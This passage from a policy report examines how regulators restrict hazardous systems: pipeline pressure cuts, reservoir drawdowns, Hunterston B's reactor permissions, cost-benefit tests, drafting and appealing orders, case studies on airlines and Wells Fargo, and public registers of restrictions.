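PHMSA proposes to close both gaps. Operators of either type of pipeline would choose between a 20% cut and the predicted failure pressure multiplied by a design factor, which is about 0.72 for most lines. The gas line in the example would have to drop to 792 psi, and the liquid line to 684 psi. The proposal was open for comment until 8 September 2026. It would also relax some current rules by giving operators of liquid pipelines a year to deal with defects that they must now schedule for repair within 60 or 180 days. The Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, warned PHMSA against deregulating without considering safety.

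If a pressure reduction lasts more than 365 days, the operator must notify PHMSA and explain the delay. The operator of a gas line must also give technical reasons why it is safe to keep operating at the reduced pressure, and the operator of a liquid line must take further remedial action. Neither needs PHMSA's prior approval to continue.

### Lowering a reservoir

Water pressure increases with depth, so a deeper reservoir pushes on more of the dam and pushes harder at the bottom. The total horizontal thrust on each metre of the dam's length is

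*F* = ½*ρgh*<sup>2</sup>,

where *ρ* is the density of water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the depth. At 50 m the thrust on each metre equals the weight of 1,250 tonnes. At 40 m it is 800 tonnes. Lowering the water by a fifth has cut the thrust by 36%.

The overturning moment, which tends to tip the dam over, falls even more. The thrust acts, in effect, one third of the way up from the base to the water surface, so lowering the water also shortens the lever arm. The moment is therefore proportional to *h*<sup>3</sup> and drops by 49%.

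This calculation is for a concrete dam that might slide or tip, and it leaves out several other loads. Water that seeps under the dam pushes it upwards, which makes it slide more easily. Silt presses against the upstream face, and an earthquake adds further forces. Lowering the water doesn't necessarily reduce any of these loads by 36%.

An earth dam, by contrast, can fail because water seeps through it and gradually carries the soil away. The pressure that drives the seepage is roughly proportional to the water's depth, so lowering the water by the same 10 m may reduce that pressure by only about 20%. Lowering the water too fast can also damage an earth dam, because the wet upstream slope loses the water's support before it has drained, and may slip. So the regulator has to limit the speed of lowering as well as the final level.

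A dam owner also has less control over the reservoir level than a pipeline operator has over pressure. If the outlets are too small to keep up, a flood can refill the reservoir in days, and the restriction then fails when the dam is under the most strain. Lowering the level can also remove more of the stored water than the change in depth suggests, because reservoirs are usually widest at the top. In one shaped like an upside-down cone, the top 10 m of a 50 m depth hold 49% of the water.

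### Running a cracked reactor for a few months at a time

Lowering the pressure or the water level gives the owner time to make a repair. At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station on the west coast of Scotland, no repair was possible because nobody could replace the graphite bricks in the reactor cores. Each of the two cores had about 3,000 bricks, which slowed the neutrons and formed the channels for the fuel, the cooling gas and the control rods. Radiation shrinks graphite and eventually cracks it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, could only decide how much longer the reactors could run.

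The main worry was the control rods, which shut the reactor down. If enough bricks cracked and moved, a channel could bend and stop a rod from going in, especially during an earthquake. Each reactor had 81 rods. Twelve were extra flexible and could shut the reactor down on their own, and a nitrogen system could then keep it shut down. ONR treated both systems as a reserve. EDF, the operator, had to show that every rod would go in when required, even during an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years.

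Before 2018, EDF's analysis showed that Reactor 3's core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and EDF intended to stay below 350. In March 2018 an inspection found that the reactor had passed 350 but was well short of 700. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) explains that EDF's predictions had not allowed for one cracked brick causing its neighbours to crack. The gap between the two limits was large enough to allow for this error, which nobody had known was in the model. Reactor 3 stayed shut for more than two years while EDF prepared a new safety case, the written argument and evidence that a plant is safe to run.

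Reactor 4 was in better condition. When EDF shut it down for inspection in October 2018, its core was about nine months younger than Reactor 3's and still had fewer than 350 cracked bricks. In August 2019 ONR let it run for about four months, which would bring its core to a state similar to Reactor 3's when that reactor stopped. Inspectors had already examined Reactor 3 thoroughly, so ONR had direct evidence of the condition Reactor 4 would reach. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) calls this evidence important because some of EDF's earlier predictions had been "not wholly accurate".

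Reactor 3 had the most cracks of any reactor of its type, so there was no older core to learn from. EDF instead had to predict the damage at the end of the period with high confidence, show that the core could tolerate considerably more, and demonstrate a margin between the two. ONR had EDF update the prediction with new observations from Reactor 4, and ONR's own advisers made a separate prediction that agreed well. The main figures, from ONR's 2020 report, were these:

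| | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Level shown to be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| Bricks with two or more full-height cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

ONR agreed to about six months of operation. At the predicted rate of 162 more cracked bricks every six months, Reactor 3 would have taken about another 20 months to reach 1,331 cracked bricks, although the rate could have risen.

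The figures for bricks with two or more cracks matter more, since a brick with one narrow crack behaves much like a whole one. They also show a smaller margin. EDF estimated that a severe earthquake could cause two or more cracks in up to 100 more bricks, which would bring the total to about 150, or half the tolerable level. ONR's inspector thought 100 was probably an overestimate.

The limit rose from 700 to 1,331 as the cracks multiplied, so it is fair to ask whether it was really a limit. EDF says it always planned to justify more damage as the cores aged and its methods improved. Its newer analysis found problems too, such as that the keys joining the bricks end to end could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed, so EDF was not simply looking for a more convenient answer. But the inspector noted that 1,331 appeared to be the most the core could tolerate under the analysis, with no margin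 shown beyond it, and that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability".

ONR set each permission as a maximum core burn-up, which is the total energy the reactor has produced since it first started. Burn-up is measured in terawatt-days, and a year at 80% power adds slightly under 0.5. Cracking increases with radiation, so a reactor that stands idle for a month uses none of its permission. An operator can also track burn-up while the reactor runs, whereas EDF had to shut the reactor down to look for cracks.

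| Permission | Reactor | Maximum burn-up (terawatt-days) | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months |

ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) covers the last two permissions, which depended on satisfactory inspections that spring. EDF had already announced that it would start removing the fuel by 7 January 2022. By July 2025 the station had moved to another stage, and ONR's *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025) covers the period after the fuel was removed.

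Reactor 3's safety case before March 2018 had capped its burn-up at 16.7 terawatt-days, the same figure as the final permission. The restriction therefore left the total that the reactor could eventually produce unchanged, but made EDF stop partway, inspect the core and argue its case again with a better model. ONR was in a stronger position than the NRC at Davis-Besse, because the reactors at Hunterston B stayed off until ONR agreed to a restart.

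### When a restriction is worth its cost

A restriction is worth imposing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the lost service plus the harm from whatever people use instead. In symbols, restrict if

*p*<sub>0</sub>*H*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*H*<sub>1</sub> > *S* + *A*.

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability of an accident before the repair if the system runs normally, and *H*<sub>0</sub> is the harm the accident would do. With the restriction, these become *p*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>1</sub>. *S* is the value of the lost service, and *A* is the harm from the alternatives. If several restrictions pass the test, the best is the one with the largest gap between the left side and the right.

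*A* is easy to forget because it occurs outside the restricted system. If a railway closes, some of its passengers will drive, which is usually more dangerous. If a fuel pipeline shuts, lorries may carry the fuel through towns. A regulator will tend to restrict too much if it counts only accidents on the system it regulates. Other people bear much of *H*<sub>0</sub>, so an operator that counts only its own losses will tend to restrict too little.

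In an example with invented figures, a rupture of a damaged fuel pipeline would do $500 million of harm, and the best estimate of its probability before the repair is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $500,000. A pressure cut would prevent 80% of this, or $400,000, and cost $250,000 ($200,000 in lost service and $50,000 in extra road accidents), for a net gain of $150,000. A shutdown would prevent all of the expected harm but cost $750,000, for a net loss of $250,000. The operator should therefore cut the pressure.

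Now suppose that the probability could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate. Engineers are often this unsure about rare failures.

| Probability of rupture | Net gain from pressure cut | Net gain from shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | −$210,000 | −$700,000 | No restriction |
| 1 in 1,000 | $150,000 | −$250,000 | Pressure cut |
| 1 in 100 | $3,750,000 | $4,250,000 | Shutdown |

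The pressure cut becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 1,600, and the shutdown becomes the better choice at 1 in 200. Both thresholds fall within the range of uncertainty, so the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is not enough on its own to choose between the options.

If the three probabilities are equally likely, the decision should be based on their average, 0.0037, or about 1 in 270. This is nearly four times the middle estimate because the high estimate is much further from the middle, in absolute terms, than the low one is. At the average probability, the pressure cut gains $1.23 million and the shutdown $1.1 million compared with doing nothing. So in this example the uncertainty strengthens the case for a restriction, but not enough to justify the strictest one.

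Another reason to lean towards the higher figures is that estimates like these include only the ways engineers know a system can fail, and any they have missed would increase the total. EDF's model left out cracks that spread from brick to brick, and the NRC did not suspect that the vessel head at Davis-Besse was corroding.

The rule's weakness is that *H* puts deaths, a poisoned river and a day without electricity on the same scale, and people reasonably disagree about how to do that. If *H* is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the expected harm could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The rule can still show which number the decision depends on. If a restriction passes under every plausible value, there is no need to argue about the exact one.

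It can also show how much better evidence is worth. Suppose digging up the pipe would reveal which of the three probabilities is right. The operator could then choose the best response in each case, with an average gain of about $1.47 million, compared with $1.23 million from cutting the pressure without digging. The dig is therefore worth up to about $237,000, as long as the operator can do it quickly. If it takes several weeks, the operator should lower the pressure before digging.

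## Writing the order, its conditions and the right of appeal

An order restricting operations has to be clear enough for the operator to follow and a court to enforce. If the limit is vague, the operator and the inspector will argue about whether the operator has broken it. If the order doesn't state the conditions for lifting the restriction, they will argue about those too, after the operator has paid for a repair that may not be the one the regulator wanted.

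### What an order should contain

A sound order has eight parts. The table contains a draft of each, based on the earlier example of a damaged gas pipeline that was running at 1,000 psi. The legal basis and the ten days for an appeal come from real rules, and the other details are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | 49 CFR 190.233, which lets PHMSA restrict a hazardous pipeline |
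| Finding and evidence | Corrosion at mile 41 makes the line hazardous; the inspection report of 3 March predicts that the pipe would burst at 1,100 psi |
| Exact limit | No more than 800 psi at the outlet of the compressor station upstream, from 6 pm on 5 March |
| Interim measures | An alarm at 780 psi and a weekly patrol of the route for leaks |
| Lifting conditions | Replace the corroded section and pass a pressure test |
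| Who verifies | An engineer whom PHMSA accepts and who took no part in the repair |
| Review date | 5 June, with the limit staying in force unless PHMSA changes it in writing |
| Appeal | A written answer or a request for a hearing within ten days, with the limit applying in the meantime |

The operator can see from the legal basis what the regulator has to show, and can judge from the finding whether the evidence is good enough. In an April 2011 order, PHMSA (2011) put the legal basis and the right to a hearing under one heading and enclosed a copy of the regulation. An order also needs to state where the pressure limit is measured, because gas loses pressure as it flows. A line can be at 800 psi at one point and well above that nearer the compressor.

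The conditions for lifting an order can list the work to be done or describe a result. A list tells the operator what it has to do, but the operator could finish every item and still have a dangerous pipe. A required result such as "no longer hazardous" prevents the order from being lifted in that case, but the operator can't tell in advance what will satisfy the regulator. PHMSA combines the two in its safety orders, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*. PHMSA lifts the order once the operator has completed all the listed work, and must also end the order whenever it determines that the risk has gone.

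Some orders require the operator to look for further defects, which it may be reluctant to do if each discovery brings a fine. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024), staff can waive the citation and the fine for some violations that an operator finds during an extended shutdown. The violation must date from before the events that led to the shutdown, and must not be wilful or of the most serious kind. The waiver is available only if the operator needs the NRC's agreement to restart. It does not normally cover findings that the NRC assesses under its colour-coded scheme for reactors, which limits the waiver's use at power plants.

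An expiry date can apply either to the restriction or to the permission to operate. When a restriction expires, the operator returns to normal running unless the regulator acts in time. When a permission expires, the operator must stop unless it has produced its evidence in time, as at Hunterston B. An expiring permission is safer, but the operator may have to stop because the regulator is slow. A review date is milder, since the regulator must look at the case again but nothing changes automatically. PHMSA must review any emergency order that has been in force for more than 365 days and, if the hazard remains, start work on a general rule.

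The law often does not require all eight parts. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a corrective action order must contain the finding, the facts, the legal basis, the work required and the dates. PHMSA does not have to name a verifier or give specific lifting conditions. An emergency order must contain more, including "the standards and procedures for obtaining relief from the order".

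### How the powers differ

US transit agencies that receive federal money come under *49 C.F.R. § 670.21* (2016). In Britain, *The Cableway Installations Regulations 2018* cover cable cars and ski lifts, and *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* cover offshore oil and gas platforms. This report compares the British regulations as first made. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration can issue a corrective action order for a hazardous pipeline, or a safety order for one with a less urgent risk.

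| Power | Test the regulator must meet | What it can require | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transit restriction | "a substantial risk of death or personal injury" | Restrictions and prohibitions | The section gives no procedure |
| British cableway notice | The installation "is not safe" | No operation, or operation under conditions | Written withdrawal |
| British offshore prohibition | The safety measures proposed "are insufficient to fulfil the requirements" of the law | No operation | Notice that the regulator has changed its opinion |
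| PHMSA safety order | "a pipeline integrity risk to public safety, property, or the environment" | Inspection, testing, repair or other action | Work completed, or risk gone |
| PHMSA corrective action order | The pipeline "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment" | Suspended or restricted use, inspection, testing, repair or other action | Hazard gone |

Only the transit rule names audits as a ground for a restriction, alongside testing, inspection, investigation and research. An audit can also support the other powers, because none of them excludes it as evidence. But because the transit rule names audits, an operator has less room to argue that an auditor's finding is no basis for stopping trains. The transit test covers only harm to people, whereas PHMSA can also act to protect property and the environment.

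The cableway regulations suit partial restrictions best. If a chairlift is dangerous only in strong wind, the regulator can let it run on calm days. The notice must give the regulator's reasons and the date by which the operator has to comply.

The offshore rule has no such middle course. Once the regulator gives notice that the measures in a safety case are inadequate, the operator may not run the platform at all. Because the test concerns the written case, a platform could have to stop even if an inspector has found nothing wrong with its equipment. A regulator might well hesitate to impose a total ban over a modest shortfall, but this matters less because HSE's inspectors can also serve improvement notices offshore.

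Both British powers depend on the regulator's opinion, whereas the American ones require the regulator to find or determine that a danger exists. An opinion is probably easier to defend on appeal, as long as the regulator has reasons for it.

### Acting before a hearing

An operator can normally respond before PHMSA issues a corrective action order. The operator has ten days from receiving the notice to respond or ask for a hearing, and the hearing should take place within 15 days of the request. A recommended decision should follow within five business days. The process therefore takes about a month, plus the time the deciding official needs, which the rule doesn't limit.

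PHMSA can issue the order before giving notice or holding a hearing if waiting would make serious harm likely. The operator then has ten days to contest the order, and the same timetable applies to the hearing. The restriction is already in force during the month of argument.

Safety orders take much longer because the risk is less urgent. Under the 2013 version of the rule, an operator has 30 days to respond and can ask for informal talks, which begin within another 30 days. PHMSA and the operator then have 30 days to agree on a plan. If each period runs in full, PHMSA waits about 90 days before it can move to a hearing.

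An emergency order needs no advance notice or hearing. PHMSA explained in its 2019 rule that it can impose one on a whole group of pipeline operators, but only to the extent necessary to deal with an imminent hazard. It must also explain why its ordinary powers are not enough. Some people have also proposed emergency order powers for AI systems.

An emergency order takes effect before a full hearing. If an operator petitions for review, the order becomes provisional and lapses if PHMSA has not decided the petition within 30 days, unless the head of the agency determines in writing that the hazard continues. This exception is broad, but a senior official must make that determination. If nobody petitions, the 30-day limit does not apply.

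In that review, PHMSA has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the order is valid, which means that its case must be more likely right than wrong. This standard is compatible with the earlier formula, under which a 1% chance of a dangerous defect can justify a restriction, as long as the law requires proof of a risk rather than of the defect itself. The transit rule, for example, requires a substantial risk. A 5% chance that a train's brakes will fail is a substantial risk, so a regulator can be confident about the risk without being confident that there will be an accident. A law that required proof of the defect itself would prevent many restrictions that are worth imposing.

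If a pipeline contains equipment or material that PHMSA considers hazardous, the burden shifts to the operator to show that it is not hazardous in that particular line. For a safety order, a history of that equipment failing in other pipelines is enough to shift the burden. A similar rule would have suited Davis-Besse, because nozzles had cracked at every comparable plant.

If every appeal suspended the order, an operator could keep a dangerous system running by filing one. When a pipeline operator challenges PHMSA's final decision on an emergency order in court, the order stays in force unless the agency's head agrees to suspend or change it. Under British workplace law, an appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal has dealt with the appeal, but a prohibition notice continues to apply unless the tribunal directs otherwise. This seems sensible, because an inspector serves a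 prohibition notice when there is a risk of serious injury, and someone could be hurt before the appeal is decided.

Appeals against orders already in force need to be quick, because an operator that wins may still have lost a month's income. They also need to be decided by someone other than the order's author. PHMSA bars staff who investigated a case from deciding it or discussing it privately with the person who will. The hearing officer is still one of the agency's own lawyers, although an operator that petitions against an emergency order can have an administrative law judge from the wider Department of Transportation hear the case. Under the NRC's 2024 manual, a company that disputed a serious violation got a review team led from another region or office. The NRC generally aimed to reply within 90 days, which would be too slow for a plant that had to stay shut in the meantime.

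### Orders and agreements

PHMSA can fine an operator up to $272,926 a day for breaking an order, but no more than $2,729,245 for a related series of violations. At the maximum rate, a single violation reaches that limit on the tenth day. After that, if the pipeline is profitable enough, ignoring the order could cost less than obeying it. PHMSA's stronger threat is to ask the Attorney General to have a federal court enforce the order.

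Regulators often prefer to agree on a restriction with the operator. The most informal of these agreements is the NRC's confirmatory action letter, which records the steps a company has promised to take. The NRC's 2024 manual classes these letters as an additional tool, separate from orders. The promises have generally not been binding in themselves, but the NRC can issue an order if the company breaks them. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records a later update to the definition of the letters.

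In March 2002 the NRC used a confirmatory action letter to keep Davis-Besse shut. It sent the letter six days after FirstEnergy found the cavity, much less time than staff had spent on the shutdown order the previous autumn. The comparison is slightly unfair to the order, because by March the reactor was already off and the company could hardly argue that it was fit to run. A letter is a good way to keep a system shut once it has stopped, but a poor way to make an unwilling operator stop it.

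A consent order is also negotiated, but it binds the operator. When PHMSA and a pipeline company agree on one, the company accepts the agency's jurisdiction and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The order must state the work required and the time allowed. Agreeing to one can avoid a hearing. If talks over a safety order fail, PHMSA cannot use the company's admissions against it at the hearing.

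A consent decree goes further because a judge approves the agreement and it becomes a court order, so a company that breaks it can be held in contempt. It is usually the slowest option, since the government has to bring a case and the judge has to review the terms. Changing the decree later normally means going back to court. A consent decree is also the most open option. In pollution cases, the US Justice Department normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment before the judge approves a decree.

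Negotiation can produce more extensive repairs than the regulator could easily have ordered. According to its 2026 guidance, the NRC agrees to settlement talks partly to get more comprehensive corrective action than it would expect from ordinary enforcement. But in a private negotiation, a regulator could trade away part of the restriction. Publishing the agreed limit and the evidence for it would make that harder. PHMSA can publish a company's responses to enforcement online, and a company that wants to redact a passage must explain why in writing.

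### Azur Air's 82 days

Azur Air, a Russian holiday airline, had so many delays and cancellations in early 2026 that Russia's transport inspectorate examined it from 19 February to 5 March. CAPA's *Russia FAVT restricts Azur Air's AOC* (2026) describes the examination as an audit. On 12 March the aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, shortened the airline's operating certificate so that it would expire on 8 June. FlightGlobal (2026) reported that the regulator would revoke the certificate if Azur Air had not corrected the violations by then. The airline also had to draw up a plan, audit its own maintenance department and reduce its flight schedule. Azur Air insisted that its schedule would not be affected, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction to reduce it.

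*Azur Air eliminated almost all Rostransnadzor remarks on airworthiness and fleet* (www1.ru, 2026) quotes Rosaviatsia's head, Dmitry Yadrov, as saying that the airline had dealt with almost all the findings by 30 April. Yadrov lifted the restriction on 2 June, six days early, so the end date passed without a revocation. He based his decision on inspections and a review of the airline's application and documents, according to *Росавиация сняла ограничения с сертификата эксплуатанта Azur Air* (ПРАЙМ, 2026).

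Six of the airline's aircraft could fly, but three stayed on the ground because inspectors using a borescope, a camera on a thin tube, had found readings outside the normal range in their engines. The airline had shortened the intervals between such inspections, given its crews more simulator training and changed how it stocked spare parts, according to Interfax's *Росавиация сняла ограничения сертификата AZUR air*. It was sensible to clear the airline without clearing every aircraft, since a company can improve its maintenance while some of its engines are still worn.

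The end date gave Azur Air a strong reason to act, but making flights before 8 June safer depended on the reduced schedule and the extra checks.

Another Russian airline, Izhavia, did not get its certificate back. On 30 April 2026 Rosaviatsia gave it until 28 July to fix violations that included releasing an aircraft before completing all its required maintenance. ch-aviation (2026) reported that the airline could operate normally in the meantime. A follow-up inspection in July found that the most important problems remained, and Rosaviatsia revoked the certificate from 1 August. About 46,000 people held tickets for later flights, according to Flymag's *Russia Grounds Izhavia After Regulator Revokes Airline’s Operating Certificate* (2026).

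On 31 July, Izhavia asked a court to cancel the revocation and to suspend it while the case was being considered. Izhavia argued that it had corrected the findings and that some of the remaining issues were only paperwork. Agreeing on precise conditions for lifting the restrictions in April would have left much less to dispute.

### Wells Fargo's seven years

The Federal Reserve's restriction on Wells Fargo, a large American bank, concerned governance rather than physical safety. After a scandal over sham customer accounts and other abuses, the Fed decided that the bank had pursued growth without properly managing its risks. On 2 February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in total assets it held at the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank could still take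 deposits and make loans. The restriction was part of a consent order that every current director had to sign (Federal Reserve, 2018).

Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018), a law firm's summary, sets out the terms of the cap on the bank's assets. The Fed measured assets as an average over two quarters, so a brief rise in deposits would not necessarily breach the cap. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to adopt and carry out approved plans for better oversight and risk management, and obtain an independent review by 30 September 2018. The reviewers had to be outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and the Fed had to be satisfied with the result. A second independent review would follow once the improvements had become part of the bank's normal work, but lifting the cap did not depend on it.

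The cap lasted until 3 June 2025, almost seven years after the original date for the first review. Before removing it, the Fed also did its own assessment of the bank's governance and risk management, according to *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (Federal Reserve, 2025). The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed that the bank had completed both reviews and had shown that its improvements were effective.

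Because the cap had no expiry date, Wells Fargo could not wait for it to end. But the terms also set no date for the Fed to decide whether a cap of that size was still justified. A limit fixed in dollars becomes stricter as prices rise. With inflation of 3% a year, the cap would have lost about a fifth of its real value over the seven years and four months it lasted. At a scheduled review, the Fed could have raised the cap, or given reasons for keeping it the same, without releasing the bank from the conditions for lifting it.

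Azur Air's restriction ended after 82 days. Many of the airline's problems were in how it managed maintenance, and 82 days is a short time to show that those had changed. Inspectors can examine an engine in an afternoon, but they need much longer to find out whether managers will keep to a new procedure when it costs them money.

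## Telling the public

If passengers had known in May that Izhavia might lose its certificate that summer, they could have booked their August flights with another airline. Passengers can make that choice without the inspectors' report if they know that a restriction or deadline exists, what it limits, why the regulator imposed it, what would lift it, and whether it is still in force.

Warning people at risk and publishing an audit have different requirements. A family living below a weak dam needs to know how far a flood would reach and how soon it would arrive. A seismic stability analysis wouldn't help the family, though it might help the owner of a similar dam. The warning has to quickly reach people who aren't looking for it, while the report can be posted online for anyone who wants it. Regulators mostly publish something in between, such as a register of notices or the dashboard of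 speed restrictions that Boston's transit agency keeps. These are easy to read but help only people who think to check them.

### California's restricted dams

Under section 6429 of the California Water Code, the state can restrict a reservoir if the dam's owner breaks the dam safety rules. The state must post a report on these restrictions and update it every year. The report lists each reservoir, the level of hazard downstream, the date of the restriction and the reason for it, and any steps the owner reports taking or planning. If no restrictions are in force, the state has to post that too, which is sensible because an empty page could otherwise mean that someone forgot to update it.

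CBS 8's *City of San Diego releases billions of gallons of water from reservoirs* reproduces five entries from state information dated September 2023. The entry for Lake Hodges rates the dam's condition "Unsatisfactory", the lowest rating, and its downstream hazard "Extremely High". According to IRWD, a California water district, that hazard class generally means that a failure would put at least 1,000 people at risk. The restriction dates from 2 February 2023, and the reason is given in one word, "Seismic". The owner, the City of San Diego, reports that it is making repairs and developing longer-term improvements.

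The entry leaves out the limit itself. CBS 8 reports that the water may not rise higher than 280 feet above sea level. The law doesn't require the state to publish that figure. Momin and D'Agostino mapped every restricted dam for the news site CalMatters in *These 42 California dams face safety issues*, and compiled the lost capacity from data the state had sent them.

The entries also give no condition for lifting a restriction. They give only the owner's plans, which residents can compare to see roughly how far each owner has got. Escondido had designed a replacement for its Lake Wohlford dam, under restriction since 2007, and was applying for environmental permits. At El Capitan, more than eight years into a restriction, San Diego still needed further analysis to decide whether the dam required any work. At Morena, after almost two years, the city planned to hire consultants.

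The ratings are harder to interpret. Sharon Tapia of the state's Division of Safety of Dams told CBS 8 that "unsatisfactory" means it is unsafe to store water at the normal level. But IRWD notes that its Rattlesnake Dam has the highest rating, "satisfactory", with a restricted capacity. So one rating seems to describe a dam with a full reservoir, and the other a dam with the restriction in force. In LAist's *These California Dams Need Repairs*, a second official from the division declined to call any of the 42 restricted dams unsafe, because the restrictions were reducing the extra risk. Residents could reasonably be confused, so it would help to publish two ratings, one for the normal water level and one for the restricted level.

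California's flood maps are more useful to people at risk. Each one must show the edge of the flood, its arrival time, and its greatest depth and speed, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *General FAQs*. The map for Lake Hodges shows water reaching Del Mar on the coast. However, it assumes a full reservoir, and the restriction has removed nearly 30,000 acre-feet from an original capacity of about 38,000. Assuming a full reservoir is cautious for planning an evacuation, but the map doesn't show residents how much the restriction has reduced the danger.

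A restriction can also affect the people it protects. San Diego released six billion gallons from El Capitan in 2023 to keep the water below the limit. A woman who lives downstream told CBS 8 that she hadn't realised how much water that was, and wondered what the next release would do to the land around her. A notice to residents should mention planned releases as well as the risk of collapse.

Anyone other than a dam's owner or the owner's representatives has to make a records request to see the department's files on that dam. The department also publishes an open dataset, *i17 California Jurisdictional Dams* (2023), which lists each dam's condition and whether a storage restriction applies. It published versions in both January and April 2024, so it can evidently update the dataset more than once a year, which is all the law requires.

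### Britain's register of notices

Britain's *Environment and Safety Information Act 1988* requires authorities to keep public registers of certain safety notices. Authorities must let people inspect the registers for free and provide an index for finding the entries for a particular building. Each entry must give enough detail to convey the substance of the notice. The Act excludes notices that protect only people at work, presumably because the public is not in danger. HSE's *Register of convictions and notices* links to an online register of the enforcement notices HSE has issued in the past five years.

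Notices can appear late in the public register. If the recipient has a right to appeal, the authority waits until the appeal period ends and then has 14 days to make the entry. If there is an appeal, the authority waits until it is over. For example, if an inspector stops a fairground ride today and the owner has three weeks to appeal, the register might not show the notice for five weeks, or for months if the owner does appeal. The delay matters more when the notice lets the ride run with fewer passengers than when it stops the ride, because people are still getting on.

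The delay also gives companies a reason to appeal. Local Government Lawyer advises that simply complying with a notice may cause problems later, and cites HSE's public register of notices that nobody has appealed. A company that expects a customer to search the register before signing a contract can delay the notice's appearance there by appealing.

The Act's rules on recording repairs are better. Once the authority is satisfied that the recipient has complied, it must record this within seven days and keep the entry for at least three years from the date of the notice. In October 2025, for example, the Crown Premises Fire Safety Inspectorate still listed a December 2024 notice about fire safety at Chelmsford prison, with the status "Complied with". Readers can see that the prison had a problem and that the inspectorate accepts it has been dealt with. If the authority withdraws a notice,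 it must delete the entry within seven days.

Northern Ireland is outside the Act, but its workplace safety regulator, HSENI, does something similar. HSENI's *Public Register of Prosecutions and Enforcement Notices* keeps notices for five years.

### Detained ships and Norwegian rigs

AMSA's list of detentions for December 2016 is more detailed than either register. It gives the defects, the conditions of release, and the start and end times of each detention. But every ship on it had already been released, so the list came too late to serve as a warning.

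The list may be most useful to companies that hire ships. It names the charterer in 11 of the 13 cases and the classification society in all of them. A separate field lists serious defects that AMSA connects with the society's work. Only one ship had such a defect, a crane that could not swing the rescue boat out. Three entries have photographs, including one of untreated sewage.

Some entries describe individual crew members. One is about a man with a second-degree burn to his thumb who was kept at work against medical instructions. Another is about one seafarer who had not received his full wages for two months. AMSA left out both names, but anyone on board would know who they were, and so would an employer looking for the person who complained.

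Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, publishes the results of audits whether or not they lead to a restriction. In May 2024 it examined information and communications technology (ICT) security, electrical systems and technical safety at COSL, a drilling company. Havtil (2024) reported 17 breaches of the regulations and gave COSL until 15 August, about 14 weeks after the audit, to explain how it would address them. Havtil withheld some of its observations under section 24 of Norway's Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that would make a crime easier to commit. It disclosed this and cited the provision, so readers know the published report is incomplete. The summary has no field showing whether COSL has since fixed the problems.

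| | California's dams | British notices | Australian detentions | Norwegian audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | Not a required field | Part of the notice's substance | The ship may not sail | None, unless a separate order follows |
| The reason | One word in the published examples | Part of the notice's substance | Each serious defect | Each breach, apart from those withheld |
| What would lift it | Owner's plans only | No separate field | Conditions of release | Deadline for the company's reply |
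| Timing | At least yearly | After the appeal or appeal period | Monthly list | After the audit |
| Held back | Dam files, unless someone requests them | Trade secrets, with a note | Crew members' names | Security details, with a note |
| After repair | Leaves the list of current restrictions | Marked within seven days, kept three years | Time of release | No closing entry in the summary |

None of the four gives all the facts the public needs while a restriction is in force. The Australian list comes closest, but it appears too late to warn anybody.

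### Whether publicity changes conduct

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces, much as HSE does in Britain. In 2009 it began issuing a press release whenever it announced a fine of $40,000 or more, and it sent each release to the newspaper nearest the workplace. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*.

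An economist used the $40,000 cutoff to test whether the press releases worked. A factory fined $39,000 is probably very similar to one fined $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above the cutoff than after fines just below it, the press release is the likely reason. This reasoning fails if companies can easily bargain their fines down to just below the cutoff, because the two groups would then differ in other ways.

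*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that a press release led other workplaces to comply much better with safety rules and to have fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Duke University, where he worked, reported that compliance improved by 73%, and that nearby workplaces improved more than if OSHA had inspected each of them. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

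These effects are surprisingly large for a page of text, and Johnson's *Online Appendix* discusses one way they could be inflated. OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change which workplaces it inspects. If inspectors found violations at five of ten workshops before a press release and at two of ten different workshops afterwards, violations would seem to have fallen by 60%, even if no workshop had changed anything. The effects could also be understated, if workers who read the story complain about their own employers and bring inspectors to the worst sites. The fall in injuries eases the concern about which sites get inspected, because people get hurt whether or not an inspector visits. Johnson has put the study's materials in a public archive, where other researchers can check them.

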